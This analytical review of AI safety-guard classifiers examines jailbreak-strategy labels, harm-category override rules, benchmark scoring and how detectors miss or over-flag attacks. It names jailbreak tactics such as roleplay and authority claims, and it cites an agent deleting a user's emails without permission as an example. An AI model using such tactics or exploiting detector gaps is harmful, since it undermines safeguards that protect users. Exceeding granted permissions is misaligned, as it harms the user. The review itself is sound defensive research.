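WildGuardTrain's generated prompts fall into the same four groups as the letters from the first section. About half of the harmful prompts are direct requests. The "adversarial" prompts are direct requests, both harmful and harmless, rewritten with jailbreak tactics collected from real conversations. In one harmless example, a mystery writer asks for ideas for putting a character in danger and surrounds the request with assurances about ethics and responsibility.

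| Example | Group in WildGuardTrain | Items | GLiGuard's strategy label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The villain's letter to the real former partner | Harmful, adversarial | 20,547 | One of 11 strategies |
| The same letter, requested outright | Harmful, direct | 22,575 | One of 11 strategies |
| The villain's letter to an invented character | Harmless, adversarial | 20,389 | Benign |
| The polite letter about a bicycle | Harmless, direct | 11,849 | Benign |

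(A prompt counts twice if the dataset pairs it with both a refusal and a compliant answer.)

The prompts in the second row are the clearest problem. They make up 52% of the harmful items and were written as plain requests, but the procedure called for GPT-4.1 to give each one a jailbreak strategy. It may have used a vague label such as "policy evasion". A guard trained on these examples could learn to assign a jailbreak strategy to a direct request for a threatening letter.

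The third row is easier to defend, because a novelist's harmless request doesn't meet GLiGuard's definition of roleplay. But GLiGuard uses the same "benign" label for the letter about the bicycle and for a prompt that actually tries to override a chatbot's instructions for a harmless purpose. AprielGuard's training data had a separate group for safe but adversarial prompts.

As a result, the strategy label partly repeats the verdict. Every unsafe prompt has a strategy and no safe prompt does, so only the choice among the 11 strategies adds information. In WildGuardTrain, jailbreak form and harm are separate, and the adversarial form is more common among harmless items (63%) than among harmful ones (48%). An override rule that treats GLiGuard's strategy label as an independent check therefore relies on a signal the guard learned from the same verdicts.

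The strategy labels are also incomplete, because Rao and colleagues built each adversarial prompt from two to seven tactics but GPT-4.1 recorded only one strategy. Some tactics would share a GLiGuard label, so fewer labels are missing than tactics. But a prompt that combines roleplay with a claim of authority should have both the "roleplay bypass" and "social engineering" labels.

Harm categories have the same problem. If 35% of WildGuardTrain's unsafe texts had several harms, as in GuardZoo, about 15,000 of the 43,122 harmful items in the table would lack at least one correct category. The true number depends on how GLiGuard's 14 categories overlap. On such items, the training loss pushes GLiGuard away from the missing categories (see the previous section).

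Zaratiana and colleagues skipped the safe texts to save annotation costs. Labelling all four groups in the table would have required about 75% more calls to GPT-4.1. With those extra calls, and instructions to select every strategy that applied or none, GPT-4.1 could have labelled strategies independently of the verdict.

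## Do finer labels improve the safe-or-unsafe decision?

Training a guard on harm categories and strategy labels can improve its verdicts if learning them helps it recognise unsafe texts. The labels can also change a verdict after training, if a rule lets them override it. To measure either effect, an experiment has to change how the guard uses these labels and keep everything else the same. Comparisons between finished guards can't isolate these effects, because the guards also differ in size and training data.

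### GLiGuard's override rules

For each prompt, GLiGuard returns a safety output S (safe or unsafe), a set of harm categories H and a set of jailbreak strategies J. Either set can contain the label "benign". Zaratiana and colleagues compared four rules for the final verdict:

| Rule | The verdict is "unsafe" if |
|---|---|
| Safety only | S = unsafe |
| Safety + harm | S = unsafe, or H ⊈ {benign} |
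| Safety + strategy | S = unsafe, or J ⊈ {benign} |
| Safety + harm + strategy | S = unsafe, or H ⊈ {benign}, or J ⊈ {benign} |

H ⊈ {benign} means that H contains at least one label other than "benign".

Suppose the safety output marks the villain's letter to the real former partner as safe, but the guard labels the letter as violence. The harm override would correct the verdict to "unsafe". But it would also flag the letter to an invented character if the guard labelled that letter as violence. These overrides only change "safe" to "unsafe", so they can catch more unsafe prompts but can't remove false alarms.

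All four rules use the same trained model's outputs, so the experiment isolates the effect of the overrides. It doesn't show whether training on harm categories improved the safety output, because even the "safety only" results come from a model that learned all the labels.

The table gives F1 scores on five prompt benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Safety only | Safety + harm | Safety + strategy | Safety + harm + strategy |
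|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 73.0 | 69.0 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 85.7 | 85.2 | 84.5 | 84.4 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 93.4 | 97.7 | 95.6 | 98.7 |
| HarmBench | 95.8 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 99.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 87.4 | 87.5 | 87.3 | 87.4 |
| Average | 87.0 | 87.7 | 87.2 | 87.3 |

Harm categories raise the average score by 0.7 points, and jailbreak-strategy labels raise it by 0.2. Using both is worse than using harm categories alone. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, every override lowers the score, by up to 6.1 points.

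Zaratiana and colleagues suggest that strategy labels add little because the safety output already catches most jailbreaks. Another possible explanation is that the strategy labels in the training data partly repeated the safe-or-unsafe verdict, as described in the previous section.

### Benchmarks without safe prompts

The gains come almost entirely from SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, and both appear to contain only unsafe prompts. Zaratiana and colleagues say only that such benchmarks have a high proportion of adversarial or clearly harmful prompts. Scores from other guards allow a stricter check. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, count 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests and 239 in HarmBench, and report F1 scores for 21 models. If all n prompts in a test are unsafe, false positives are impossible, and a guard that catches k of them scores

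F1 = 2k / (n + k)

Only certain scores are then possible, and every score in the *GuardReasoner* comparison is one of them. For example, 98.99 on SimpleSafetyTests corresponds to catching 98 of 100 prompts, and 91.86 on HarmBench corresponds to catching 203 of 239.

GLiGuard's own F1 of 93.4 should be impossible on a test with 100 unsafe prompts, because catching 87 gives 93.0 and catching 88 gives 93.6. Zaratiana and colleagues may have used a different version of the test or averaged several runs.

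On an all-unsafe test, extra flags cost nothing, and a guard that called every text unsafe would score 100. Separating these two benchmarks from the other three reverses the result:

| Rule | Average on SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench | Average on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 94.6 | 82.0 |
| Safety + harm | 98.4 | 80.6 |
| Safety + strategy | 97.1 | 80.7 |
| Safety + harm + strategy | 99.0 | 79.6 |

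Where a false alarm can lower the score, the safety output does best on its own.

If SimpleSafetyTests has no safe prompts, the harm override raises the share of unsafe prompts caught from about 88% to 96%, which is still a substantial improvement. A service that considers a missed prompt much worse than a false alarm might reasonably accept additional false alarms, but the five-benchmark average doesn't show how many the override adds.

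The average also gives every benchmark the same weight, so the 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests count as much as the 1,680 in OpenAI's benchmark. Weighted by the prompt counts in *GuardReasoner*, the average is 81.7 for the safety output and 80.3 with the harm override. The weighted average leaves out Aegis 2.0 because *GuardReasoner* gives no count for it, but the override lowers the score there too.

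Zaratiana and colleagues made the harm override GLiGuard's default because it had the best average, then reported the guard's main results on the same benchmarks. This gave the chosen rule an advantage that might not carry over to new data. Choosing the rule on separate data would have avoided this problem. The choice did not affect GLiGuard's rank in their comparison, which is fourth of seven guards on prompts whether it scores 87.0 or 87.7.

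### The same test on responses

For responses, Zaratiana and colleagues tested only the harm override, because the strategy labels apply to prompts:

| Rule | HarmBench | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | XSTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 88.9 | 84.9 | 82.0 | 75.0 | 82.7 |
| Safety + harm | 91.0 | 84.5 | 81.1 | 74.3 | 82.7 |

Applying the harm override to responses leaves the average score unchanged. HarmBench gains 2.1 points, and the other three benchmarks lose between 0.4 and 0.9. One of them, XSTest, focuses on harmless text that looks harmful, and Zaratiana and colleagues say that surface cues in it sometimes trigger the harm categories. They keep the override for responses so that prompts and responses follow the same rule.

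GLiGuard also has a rule that works in the opposite direction, changing the final verdict on a response to "safe" if the guard decides that the main model refused the request. This can remove false alarms, but a response wrongly labelled as a refusal would get through even if the guard had found a harm in it. The published tables don't compare results with and without this rule.

### How accurate an override has to be

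An override raises F1 only if enough of its new flags are correct. Suppose it adds a correct flags and b false alarms. From the definition of F1, the score rises if

a / (a + b) > F1 / 2

where F1 is the score before the override. With GLiGuard's starting score of 73.0 on OpenAI's benchmark, at least 36.5% of the new flags had to be correct to avoid lowering the score. The score fell with every override, so each must have added nearly two false alarms or more for every unsafe prompt it caught. On Aegis 2.0, the required share was about 43%, and the overrides failed to reach it there too.

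This calculation assumes that the published figures are unsafe F1 scores. Zaratiana and colleagues call them "macro-averaged F1", which could mean the average of the F1 scores for unsafe and safe texts. But on a test with only unsafe prompts, that average could not exceed 50 unless the guard flagged every prompt, so the figures are probably unsafe F1 scores.

The required share is always 50% or less, so an override can raise F1 even if more than half of its new flags are wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged prompts. A moderator may be willing to review two prompts to find one real threat, but a chatbot that blocks automatically would refuse a harmless prompt for each wrong flag.

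### Why more labels cause more false alarms

With an override, a harmless text has to avoid every harm and strategy label, since one wrong label is enough to flag it. Suppose a guard has k such labels and each is wrongly assigned to a share p of harmless texts. If the errors are independent, the share of harmless texts with at least one wrong label is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each label wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless texts, independently of the others, the 14 harm categories would together flag about 6.8% of harmless texts. Adding 11 strategy labels would raise this to about 11.8%, even though each label would still look accurate by itself.

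Real errors are unlikely to be independent. All of GLiGuard's scores depend on the same text, so one alarming word can raise several of them. The total depends on how much the errors overlap:

| How the labels' errors overlap | 14 labels | 25 labels |
|---|---|---|
| All labels are wrong on the same texts | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Half of each label's errors come from triggers shared by all labels | 3.7% | 6.3% |
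| Errors are independent | 6.8% | 11.8% |
| No two labels are wrong on the same text | 7.0% | 12.5% |

The final false positive rate also depends on how often the harm categories and the safety output flag the same harmless texts, because an override adds a false alarm only when the safety output has labeled a harmless text safe. Suppose the safety output flags 4% of harmless texts and the 14 harm categories together flag 6.8%. If the errors are independent, the final rate is about 10.5%. If the safety output also flags half of the harmless texts that the categories flag, the final rate is 7.4%.

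Even at the lower figure, most of the additional flags would be false alarms when unsafe prompts are rare. Among 10,000 prompts of which 100 are unsafe, raising the false positive rate from 4% to 7.4% would add about 340 false alarms. If recall improved as much as it seems to on SimpleSafetyTests, the guard would catch about 8 more unsafe prompts, so only about 2% of the new flags would be correct.

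An operator could require a higher probability for overriding a verdict than for reporting a label. If a stricter threshold reduced each label's error rate on harmless texts to 0.1%, and the errors were independent, 14 labels together would wrongly flag about 1.4% of those texts. But the stricter threshold would catch fewer of the unsafe prompts that the safety output misses. Zaratiana and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 throughout, so their results don't show whether a stricter override would have kept most of the gains.

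### GLiGuard's mistakes

Zaratiana and colleagues manually reviewed some of the guard's errors on the five prompt benchmarks. Many false positives contained a word that is alarming out of context. The guard labelled a question about charging people for a newsletter as non-violent crime, and a question about the worst part of family gatherings as hate and discrimination. It also made errors on very short prompts. For example, it flagged "Her email inbox." as a privacy violation, although the prompt doesn't indicate what anyone intends to do with the inbox.

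A strategy override can cause false alarms on prompts that have the form of an attack but no harmful aim, such as the marketing request from the first section, which opened like a jailbreak.

The published examples don't show which output caused each error. Nearly all the false positives have a harm category, but the safety output may have flagged those prompts too. To measure how many errors the override causes, Zaratiana and colleagues would have to count the errors where the safety output was "safe" and only a harm category marked the prompt as unsafe.

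Some of the apparent errors probably weren't errors. GLiGuard flagged a request for a hit man as violence, but the benchmark labelled it safe. It judged a prompt about how to "wipe out the competition" safe, but the gold label was "unsafe". Several of the disputed prompts from Aegis 2.0 were fragments of longer conversations, such as "Are you doing well today?", which nobody could judge without the rest. Zaratiana and colleagues found that all the missed prompts they examined from OpenAI's benchmark were first-person accounts of injury or self-harm, and they argue that whether such accounts are unsafe is a question of policy.

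If OpenAI's benchmark contains many unsafe prompts with the gold label "safe", some of the override's apparent false alarms are correct, and the fall from 73.0 to 69.0 exaggerates the harm the override does to the score. But the error review gives no counts, so it can't be used to correct the scores. It is also biased towards the guard in the same way as HaloGuard 1.0's review, because the developers checked only the cases where the guard disagreed with the benchmark.

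### Combining category scores instead of overriding

An override applies however confident the safety output was, so a guard that gives a text only a 10% chance of being unsafe still has to flag it if one category passes the threshold. *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) describes a guard that weighs the safety output against the category scores. It uses weighted logical rules written by people, such as "self-harm implies unsafe" or "instructions for self-harm imply self-harm". The guard considers every combination of labels and gives a lower probability to those that break a rule.

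In a simplified version, where every rule says that a category implies "unsafe" and has the same weight w, the final probability is

P(unsafe) = u / (u + (1 − u) × Πᵢ(1 − cᵢ + cᵢe^(−w)))

In this formula, u is the initial probability that the text is unsafe, cᵢ is the probability of category i, and Π means multiplying the terms for all the categories. Suppose w is 2, and the villain's letter to an invented character gets 0.1 for "unsafe" and 0.8 for violence. The final probability is 0.26, so the letter passes at a threshold of 0.5, whereas GLiGuard's override would flag it. If the initial probability were 0.4, the same violence score would give a final probability of 0.68.

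Weak signals can also combine to raise the probability. An initial probability of 0.4 and two categories at 0.3 each give 0.55. Neither category would trigger an override with a threshold of 0.5.

Kang and Li compared this method with an ensemble that takes the highest category score as the verdict. Both used the same underlying models (OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard and ToxicChat-T5), so the comparison mainly isolates the way of combining the scores. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve:

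| Benchmark | Highest category score | Weighted rules |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.876 | 0.926 |
| ToxicChat | 0.882 | 0.903 |
| XSTest | 0.810 | 0.878 |
| Overkill | 0.879 | 0.921 |
| BeaverTails | 0.797 | 0.830 |
| TwinSafety | 0.653 | 0.758 |
| Average | 0.816 | 0.869 |

The weighted rules did better on all six benchmarks. The largest gain was on TwinSafety, which Kang and Li built from pairs of safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording. In one pair, the safe prompt asks about killing people in a video game and the unsafe one asks about killing people in a village. Llama Guard alone scored 0.737 on this test, compared with 0.653 for the ensemble that included it. The other two models scored 0.607 each, and because the ensemble uses the highest unsafe rating from any model, one overcautious model can cause it to flag a safe prompt.

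These results suggest that some of the drawbacks of an override come from the crude way it uses the labels. They don't show that a guard with harm categories gives better verdicts than one without, because both methods use categories. The measure covers all thresholds, so a higher score doesn't guarantee fewer false alarms at the threshold an operator chooses.

Kang and Li's jailbreak test, like SimpleSafetyTests, contains only unsafe prompts, so it can't show whether a guard recognises attacks better or simply flags more prompts. The test used six versions of AdvBench altered by jailbreak attacks. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the weighted rules caught 98.7% of the prompts on average, compared with 74.7% for the ensemble.

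### Giving GPT-5 a list of jailbreak strategies

A taxonomy can also help a model that hasn't been trained on it, if the model's instructions include it. Giarrusso and colleagues tested this with GPT-5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and their own taxonomy of seven strategy families. They used 91 dialogues containing successful attacks from their student exercise. They left out attacks on the system's instructions and restrictions because they considered malicious intent too subjective to judge in those cases.

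GPT-5 read only the user's messages and had to decide whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. If so, it named the technique, and otherwise it answered "benign". It judged each dialogue with and without the taxonomy:

| | Detected with the taxonomy | Missed with the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Detected without it** | 58 | 2 |
| **Missed without it** | 13 | 18 |

With the taxonomy, detection rose from 60 dialogues (65.9%) to 71 (78.0%). Thirteen dialogues were detected only with the taxonomy, and two only without it. If the taxonomy made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, so the gain on these dialogues is unlikely to be due to chance. The largest gain, 29.4 percentage points, was on attacks meant to make the model state falsehoods. Detection hardly changed on attacks seeking information that could cause non-physical harm.

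However, all 91 dialogues were jailbreaks, so the experiment measured recall but not false alarms. A judge that always answered "jailbreak" would have scored 100%. A list of techniques that includes roleplay and academic framing might make GPT-5 more likely to flag novelists and students as well as attackers. To rule this out, Giarrusso and colleagues would need to test harmless dialogues that use the same framings, such as a novelist asking for a letter from the villain to another character in the book.

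The taxonomy also had an advantage because the researchers had refined it on the collection these dialogues came from. The version with the taxonomy gave GPT-5 longer and more specific instructions, too. A plain definition of jailbreaking, with a few examples and no families, might have produced some of the same improvement. Such a definition might have helped particularly with attempts to elicit falsehoods, which GPT-5 might not otherwise count as jailbreaks.

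In another test, GPT-5 read the whole conversation except the assistant's last reply and had to name the techniques. The researchers matched its free-text answers to their taxonomy and computed recall at each level:

| Level of the taxonomy | Without the taxonomy | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Families | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Techniques | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Narrower variants | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Even with the taxonomy, GPT-5 found only about a quarter of the correct families. It can apparently recognise many attacks without identifying how they work, so a better verdict doesn't mean its strategy labels are reliable. These scores also don't penalise wrong labels, so GPT-5 could have raised its recall by naming more techniques.

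Giarrusso and colleagues report only recall because, they argue, missing an attack is riskier than blocking a harmless prompt. That may be true of a single prompt, but a service receives far more harmless prompts than attacks, so its operator needs both the rate of missed attacks and the rate of wrongly blocked prompts to decide whether the taxonomy is worth using.

### Training on severity levels

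None of the experiments above trained the same guard with and without fine labels, but *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) did so with severity labels. The guard, largely from Salesforce, classifies a response as harmful or not and rates its severity from 0 (safe) to 4. For privacy invasion, a response that only discusses the subject is rated 1, and one with ready-to-use instructions is rated 4.

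Yin and colleagues trained two sizes of the guard with and without the severity task. They measured F1 on three public response benchmarks, and the share of harmful responses caught on their own test:

| | With severity task | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 8B model, public benchmarks | 84.1 | 84.5 |
| 8B model, own test | 79.2 | 78.9 |
| 3B model, public benchmarks | 82.9 | 83.1 |
| 3B model, own test | 76.4 | 76.7 |

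The differences are tiny, and three of the four favour the guard without the severity task. The paper's discussion of this experiment says the task has little or no influence on detection, but its abstract claims that including severity levels in training significantly improves detection.

The two statements might refer to different uses of severity. Yin and colleagues also used the scale to generate data, training separate language models to write responses at each level. They then looked for responses that an early version of the guard misclassified as safe. Replacing easier training examples with these harder ones raised the 8B model's F1 on the public benchmarks from 82.1 to 84.1, and its detection rate on their own test from 75.9% to 79.2%. The experiment isolates the effect of replacing easier examples, but it doesn't show how much of the gain required four severity levels. A varied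 set of harmful responses without severity ratings might have worked as well.

The severity task also made up only about 5% of the training examples (2,600 of 54,897), so there was little chance for it to affect the verdict. A guard trained with a severity rating for every response might benefit more.

Training on the safe-or-unsafe decision had a much larger effect on severity rating than the reverse. A model trained only to rate severity had a macro F1 of 69.3 on that task, compared with 78.4 for a model trained on both tasks. But the second model had about 21 times as many training examples, so the gain may come from the extra data as much as from the simpler task.

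Severity ratings can still give an operator information that the verdict doesn't. For harmful responses, both BingoGuard and Llama Guard 3 gave the word "unsafe" an average probability above 0.9 at every severity level. So an operator who wanted to block only the worst responses couldn't reliably do it by raising the threshold for an unsafe verdict.

The choice of which levels to include in the unsafe training examples also affected which responses the guard flagged. In early experiments, including level 1 responses improved results on BingoGuard's own test but worsened them on other benchmarks, probably because those benchmarks treat such responses as safe. Yin and colleagues left level 1 out of the final training data for the verdict, and the 8B model flagged only 19.3% of level 1 responses, compared with 96.7% of level 4 responses.

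### Training on explanations

GuardReasoner, the guard that Liu and colleagues built, writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. For its training data, GPT-4o received existing examples with their gold labels and wrote the steps that led to each label. Liu and colleagues compared this guard with models trained on the same source datasets using only the labels. The table gives the average F1 for detecting harmful prompts and responses, before a further stage of training on difficult examples:

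| Model size | Prompts, labels only | Prompts, with explanations | Responses, labels only | Responses, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 70.74 | 78.57 | 77.99 | 78.46 |
| 3B | 78.05 | 80.00 | 66.78 | 79.30 |
| 8B | 66.13 | 80.35 | 79.75 | 80.03 |

Explanations helped in all six comparisons, but the gain ranged from 0.3 to 14.2 points, mostly because the models trained only on labels performed unevenly. On prompts, the 8B labels-only model scored below the 1B one. It also scored below the 74.29 reached by another 8B model that Liu and colleagues trained only on the WildGuard labels, so adding three datasets apparently made it worse. The largest gains could therefore come from a problem in how the labels-only models were trained. In the three comparisons where the labels-only model scored above 77, explanations added 2.0 points or less.

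The experiment changes both the content of the training data and the amount of computation before each verdict. With explanations, the 8B guard generates about 260 tokens per text instead of 17 and takes 36 milliseconds instead of 14. To separate these effects, Liu and colleagues could train a guard on the same explanations but have it give the verdict first. If that guard did equally well, an operator could stop it after the verdict and avoid most of the delay.

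The explanations also contain information that harm categories don't. An explanation from GPT-4o may mention that a threat is fictional or that a home address belongs to a real person, while a violence or privacy label records only the conclusion. GuardReasoner's results therefore can't show whether category labels alone would improve a verdict. Testing that would require training the same guard twice on the same texts, once with verdicts alone and once with human-checked harm categories added, and comparing the two without an override.

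## How well guards name the right category

If a guard blocks the villain's letter but labels it self-harm, the verdict is right but the case goes to the wrong team. The few benchmarks that score categories as well as verdicts suggest that such errors are common, although test design accounts for some of them.

### GuardZoo before and after training

Mo and colleagues ran nine existing guards on GuardZoo without further training. They then trained eight of them on GuardZoo's own labels and tested them again. For this comparison they set aside two source datasets, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation benchmark, and split the other 25,797 texts into 80% for training and 20% for testing. The table gives the scores of five guards:

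| Guard | Unsafe F1, untrained | Macro category F1, untrained | Unsafe F1, trained | Macro category F1, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 69.9 | 3.9 | 90.5 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 68.8 | 10.3 | 89.8 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 80.2 | 26.6 | 91.3 | 70.5 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 75.1 | 39.9 | 90.5 | 69.4 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 75.6 | 40.8 | 90.9 | 69.7 |

Llama Guard 3's macro category F1 of 3.9 is an average over 15 categories, so a guard that scored 58 on one and zero on the other 14 would get the same score.

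Part of the problem is that the guard missed many unsafe texts altogether. Mo and colleagues compute category scores on unsafe texts only, but a guard that calls such a text safe returns no categories for it and loses every label. The published accuracy (A) and unsafe F1 (F) show how often this happened, because the share of all test texts that a guard correctly flags is

F(1 − A) / (2(1 − F))

For Llama Guard 3 8B, which had an accuracy of 70%, this comes to 35%. Judging by the dataset's totals and the best guard's results, about 59% of the test texts were unsafe, so Llama Guard 3 caught roughly six in ten of the unsafe texts. If it had named every category correctly in the ones it caught, its micro category F1 would have been about 74. Its actual score was 13.8, so most of the shortfall comes from errors in naming categories.

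### How much comes from mismatched taxonomies

A guard that hasn't been trained on GuardZoo has learned its own developers' categories, so a tester may have to convert them to GuardZoo's. Mo and colleagues don't explain how they did this.

Converting a guard's labels to another taxonomy can lower its score even when the original labels are correct. Qwen3Guard, for example, should label the villain's letter "Unethical Acts" and "Personally Identifiable Information" under its own taxonomy. GuardZoo's gold labels would probably be physical harm, harassment and non-violent unethical behaviour. If a tester matches each Qwen3Guard label to the GuardZoo category with the closest name, "Unethical Acts" becomes non-violent unethical behaviour, and "Personally Identifiable Information" becomes sensitive information about organisations and government. The result is one true positive, one false positive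 and two false negatives, which gives a category F1 of 0.4.

One-to-one matching also limits the score a guard can reach. Qwen3Guard has eight harm categories besides "jailbreak". If each matched a different GuardZoo category, the other seven GuardZoo categories would score zero, and a perfect guard would have a macro category F1 of 53.3. Qwen3Guard-8B scores 26.6, half of that maximum.

ShieldGemma's results suggest that the mismatch matters. Its input includes a definition of the harm to check for, so testers can use GuardZoo's own categories. The 2B and 9B versions had the highest category scores of the untrained guards, even though Qwen3Guard-8B was better at detecting unsafe texts. However, the 27B version scored only 16.7. It also did badly on ToxicChat at a fixed threshold, and the threshold may again be the reason.

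Before training, the macro category F1 of the eight guards ranged from 1.2 to 40.8. After training, seven of them scored between 67.6 and 70.5. The closeness of these later scores suggests that the first scores did not mainly measure how well each guard understood the harms. But the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from learning new names for familiar harms, because the roughly 20,600 training examples were also enough to teach the guards distinctions they had never learned.

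A fairer test would give GuardZoo's category definitions to every guard that accepts definitions. For the other guards, testers would publish the table they used to convert each guard's categories to GuardZoo's, along with the score a perfect guard could reach under that table. They would then compare guards on the categories that appear in both lists. They could also report category scores on only the unsafe texts that a guard flagged, to separate the harms it misnamed from those it missed.

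### Texts from new sources

The texts from ToxicChat and OpenAI's benchmark show what happens when a trained guard meets unfamiliar material. Mo and colleagues relabelled all of GuardZoo's sources by the same procedure, so differences in taxonomy can't explain the results here. All four single guards in this test did much worse than on familiar sources:

| Trained guard | Macro category F1, familiar sources | Macro category F1, new sources | Micro category F1, familiar sources | Micro category F1, new sources |
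|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 68.8 | 28.9 | 70.4 | 46.4 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 69.7 | 24.5 | 71.1 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 69.9 | 20.6 | 71.3 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 70.5 | 19.2 | 71.8 | 23.1 |

The macro scores may exaggerate the fall. Mo and colleagues' formula divides by all 15 categories, but the new sources probably contain few or no examples of some categories, such as agent safety. If five categories were absent and counted as zero, no guard could score above 66.7. Micro category F1, which avoids this problem, still fell by 24 to 49 points.

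Missed texts matter more here than in the first test. By the formula above, Qwen3Guard-8B correctly flagged 5.4% of the texts from new sources, and ShieldGemma-9B correctly flagged 15.4%. Both guards were tested on the same texts, so at least 15.4% of the texts were unsafe, and Qwen3Guard-8B detected at most about 35% of the unsafe ones. Its low category score is therefore largely due to the unsafe texts it missed.

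Mo and colleagues didn't report how the untrained guards performed on these two sources, so it is unclear how much training on GuardZoo helps a guard with new traffic, or whether it helps every guard.

### RouteGuard and specialist guards

Mo and colleagues argue that a single model handles many kinds of harm badly because learning the boundary for one interferes with another. An AI agent that deletes a user's emails without permission, for example, breaks a rule about agents but may not break any rule about harmful content. They built RouteGuard to divide the work:

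1. A router reads the conversation and selects any of five domains: agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. If it selects none, RouteGuard returns "safe".
2. A specialist guard for each selected domain lists the violations it finds there, or "none".
3. RouteGuard returns all the categories that the specialists listed, or "safe" if they found nothing.

For the villain's letter, the router should select physical harm, social risks and non-violent misconduct. If it left out non-violent misconduct, no specialist would check for the home address. When Mo and colleagues tried four older routing methods with the same specialists, macro category F1 was between 48.6 and 59.0. RouteGuard's routers, trained versions of Qwen3Guard, reached 67.8 to 71.0, depending on their size.

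To test for interference, Mo and colleagues compared specialists with single models of the same size. The table gives macro F1 over the categories in each domain:

| Domain (categories) | Specialist, 0.6B | Single model, 0.6B | Specialist, 4B | Single model, 4B | Specialist, 8B | Single model, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent safety (1) | 94.4 | 80.6 | 94.9 | 81.6 | 93.6 | 83.1 |
| Cybersecurity (3) | 83.7 | 80.6 | 83.3 | 81.4 | 83.7 | 81.4 |
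| Physical harm (5) | 78.6 | 73.1 | 80.8 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 78.3 |
| Non-violent misconduct (1) | 81.5 | 82.6 | 81.8 | 82.9 | 83.3 | 82.8 |
| Social risks (4) | 70.7 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 73.5 | 71.8 | 74.2 |

Specialists are much better on agent safety at every size. On social risks, which include hate speech and sexual content, they are slightly better at 0.6B but worse at 4B and 8B. This suggests that interference is not a serious problem for every kind of harm. Some social categories may even be easier to learn alongside the others.

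The gain on agent safety could also have arisen because the single model was trained on fewer texts about agents than ordinary conversations. The three datasets about agents supplied only 2,564 of the 25,797 texts, or about 10%. Mo and colleagues could test this explanation by training a single model with the agent examples repeated. If it matched the specialist, the cause would be too little training on agent texts.

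The domain scores also can't have been computed on the same basis as the overall ones. The five domains cover 14 of the 15 categories, because terrorism and organised crime is missing from the published list. Even with a zero on terrorism, the single 0.6B model's scores in the table would give an overall macro category F1 of 69.8, but the reported figure is 62.7. Each domain's test may have used only texts with violations in that domain, which would leave out false positives on other texts.

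On familiar sources, the largest complete RouteGuard system has a macro category F1 of 70.99, only 0.45 points above the best single model, Qwen3Guard-8B, at 70.54. The domain scores suggest that the gain is small because RouteGuard's 0.6B specialists do much better than the single 8B model on agent safety, which has one category, but worse on social risks, which have four.

The gain is larger at 0.6B, where RouteGuard scores 67.8 and the single model 62.7. But RouteGuard uses six 0.6B models at this size (a router and five specialists). As a control, Mo and colleagues replaced the specialists with five models that were each trained on all the categories. The control scored slightly higher than RouteGuard on macro category F1 when a 0.6B router picked two of these models for each text, so the extra models helped at least as much as the specialisation. With a 4B router, the specialists scored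 higher.

The results on the new sources are better evidence for the design. There, RouteGuard with a 4B router reached a macro category F1 of 31.0 and a micro category F1 of 53.1, which are 2.1 and 6.7 points above Llama Guard 3 8B, the best single guard, although both had almost the same unsafe F1. The router chooses among only five domains, and that choice may generalize to new texts better than a choice among 15 categories. RouteGuard still names the wrong category far more often on the new sources than on the familiar ones.

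Mo and colleagues also tested how easily a developer could add domains later. Single models trained on one domain after another got worse at naming categories, while RouteGuard kept more of its performance because its existing specialists didn't change. However, RouteGuard's router trained on a 20% sample from all the domains at each step, while the single models trained only on the new domain. A fairer comparison would give both the same sample of old examples.

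### Differences between categories

An overall score can hide large differences in which harms a guard detects. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards on rules from more than 150 published policies, including Instagram's. Language models with few safety restrictions wrote texts that broke each rule, then rewrote them as safe texts on the same topic. The scores measure verdicts within each category, so a guard can call hate speech "violence" and still be scored as correct.

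On the Instagram rules, the guards' average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. About half of the texts were unsafe, so a guard that flagged everything would score about 0.667, only slightly below the hate speech average. A guard with an F1 of 0.273 here would catch only 16% to 19% of the unsafe texts, assuming it flagged them at least as often as the safe ones.

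A low score can also reflect a difference in policy. A guard for chatbots may have no category for people who misrepresent themselves on social media, and its developers may not have wanted it to flag them. The guard would still be inadequate for an operator who enforces Instagram's rules.

Later versions of Llama Guard cover more of these rules. Between the first and fourth versions, average F1 over 23 Instagram categories rose from 0.294 to 0.605, and the score for misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. But the hate speech score fell from 0.777 in the third version to 0.734 in the fourth. Kang and colleagues warn that guards may get worse at common risks as they learn new ones, which would be another case of interference. The versions also differ in their underlying models and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of adding categories.

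The differences are smaller for a guard tested on categories from its own training data. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, describe LR-Guard, which returns a verdict and the phrases that make a prompt unsafe, but no harm categories. They trained one version on WildGuardMix and calculated its unsafe F1 for each category in that dataset's test set. The scores ranged from 84.85 for stereotypes and discrimination to 100 for both hate speech and disinformation.

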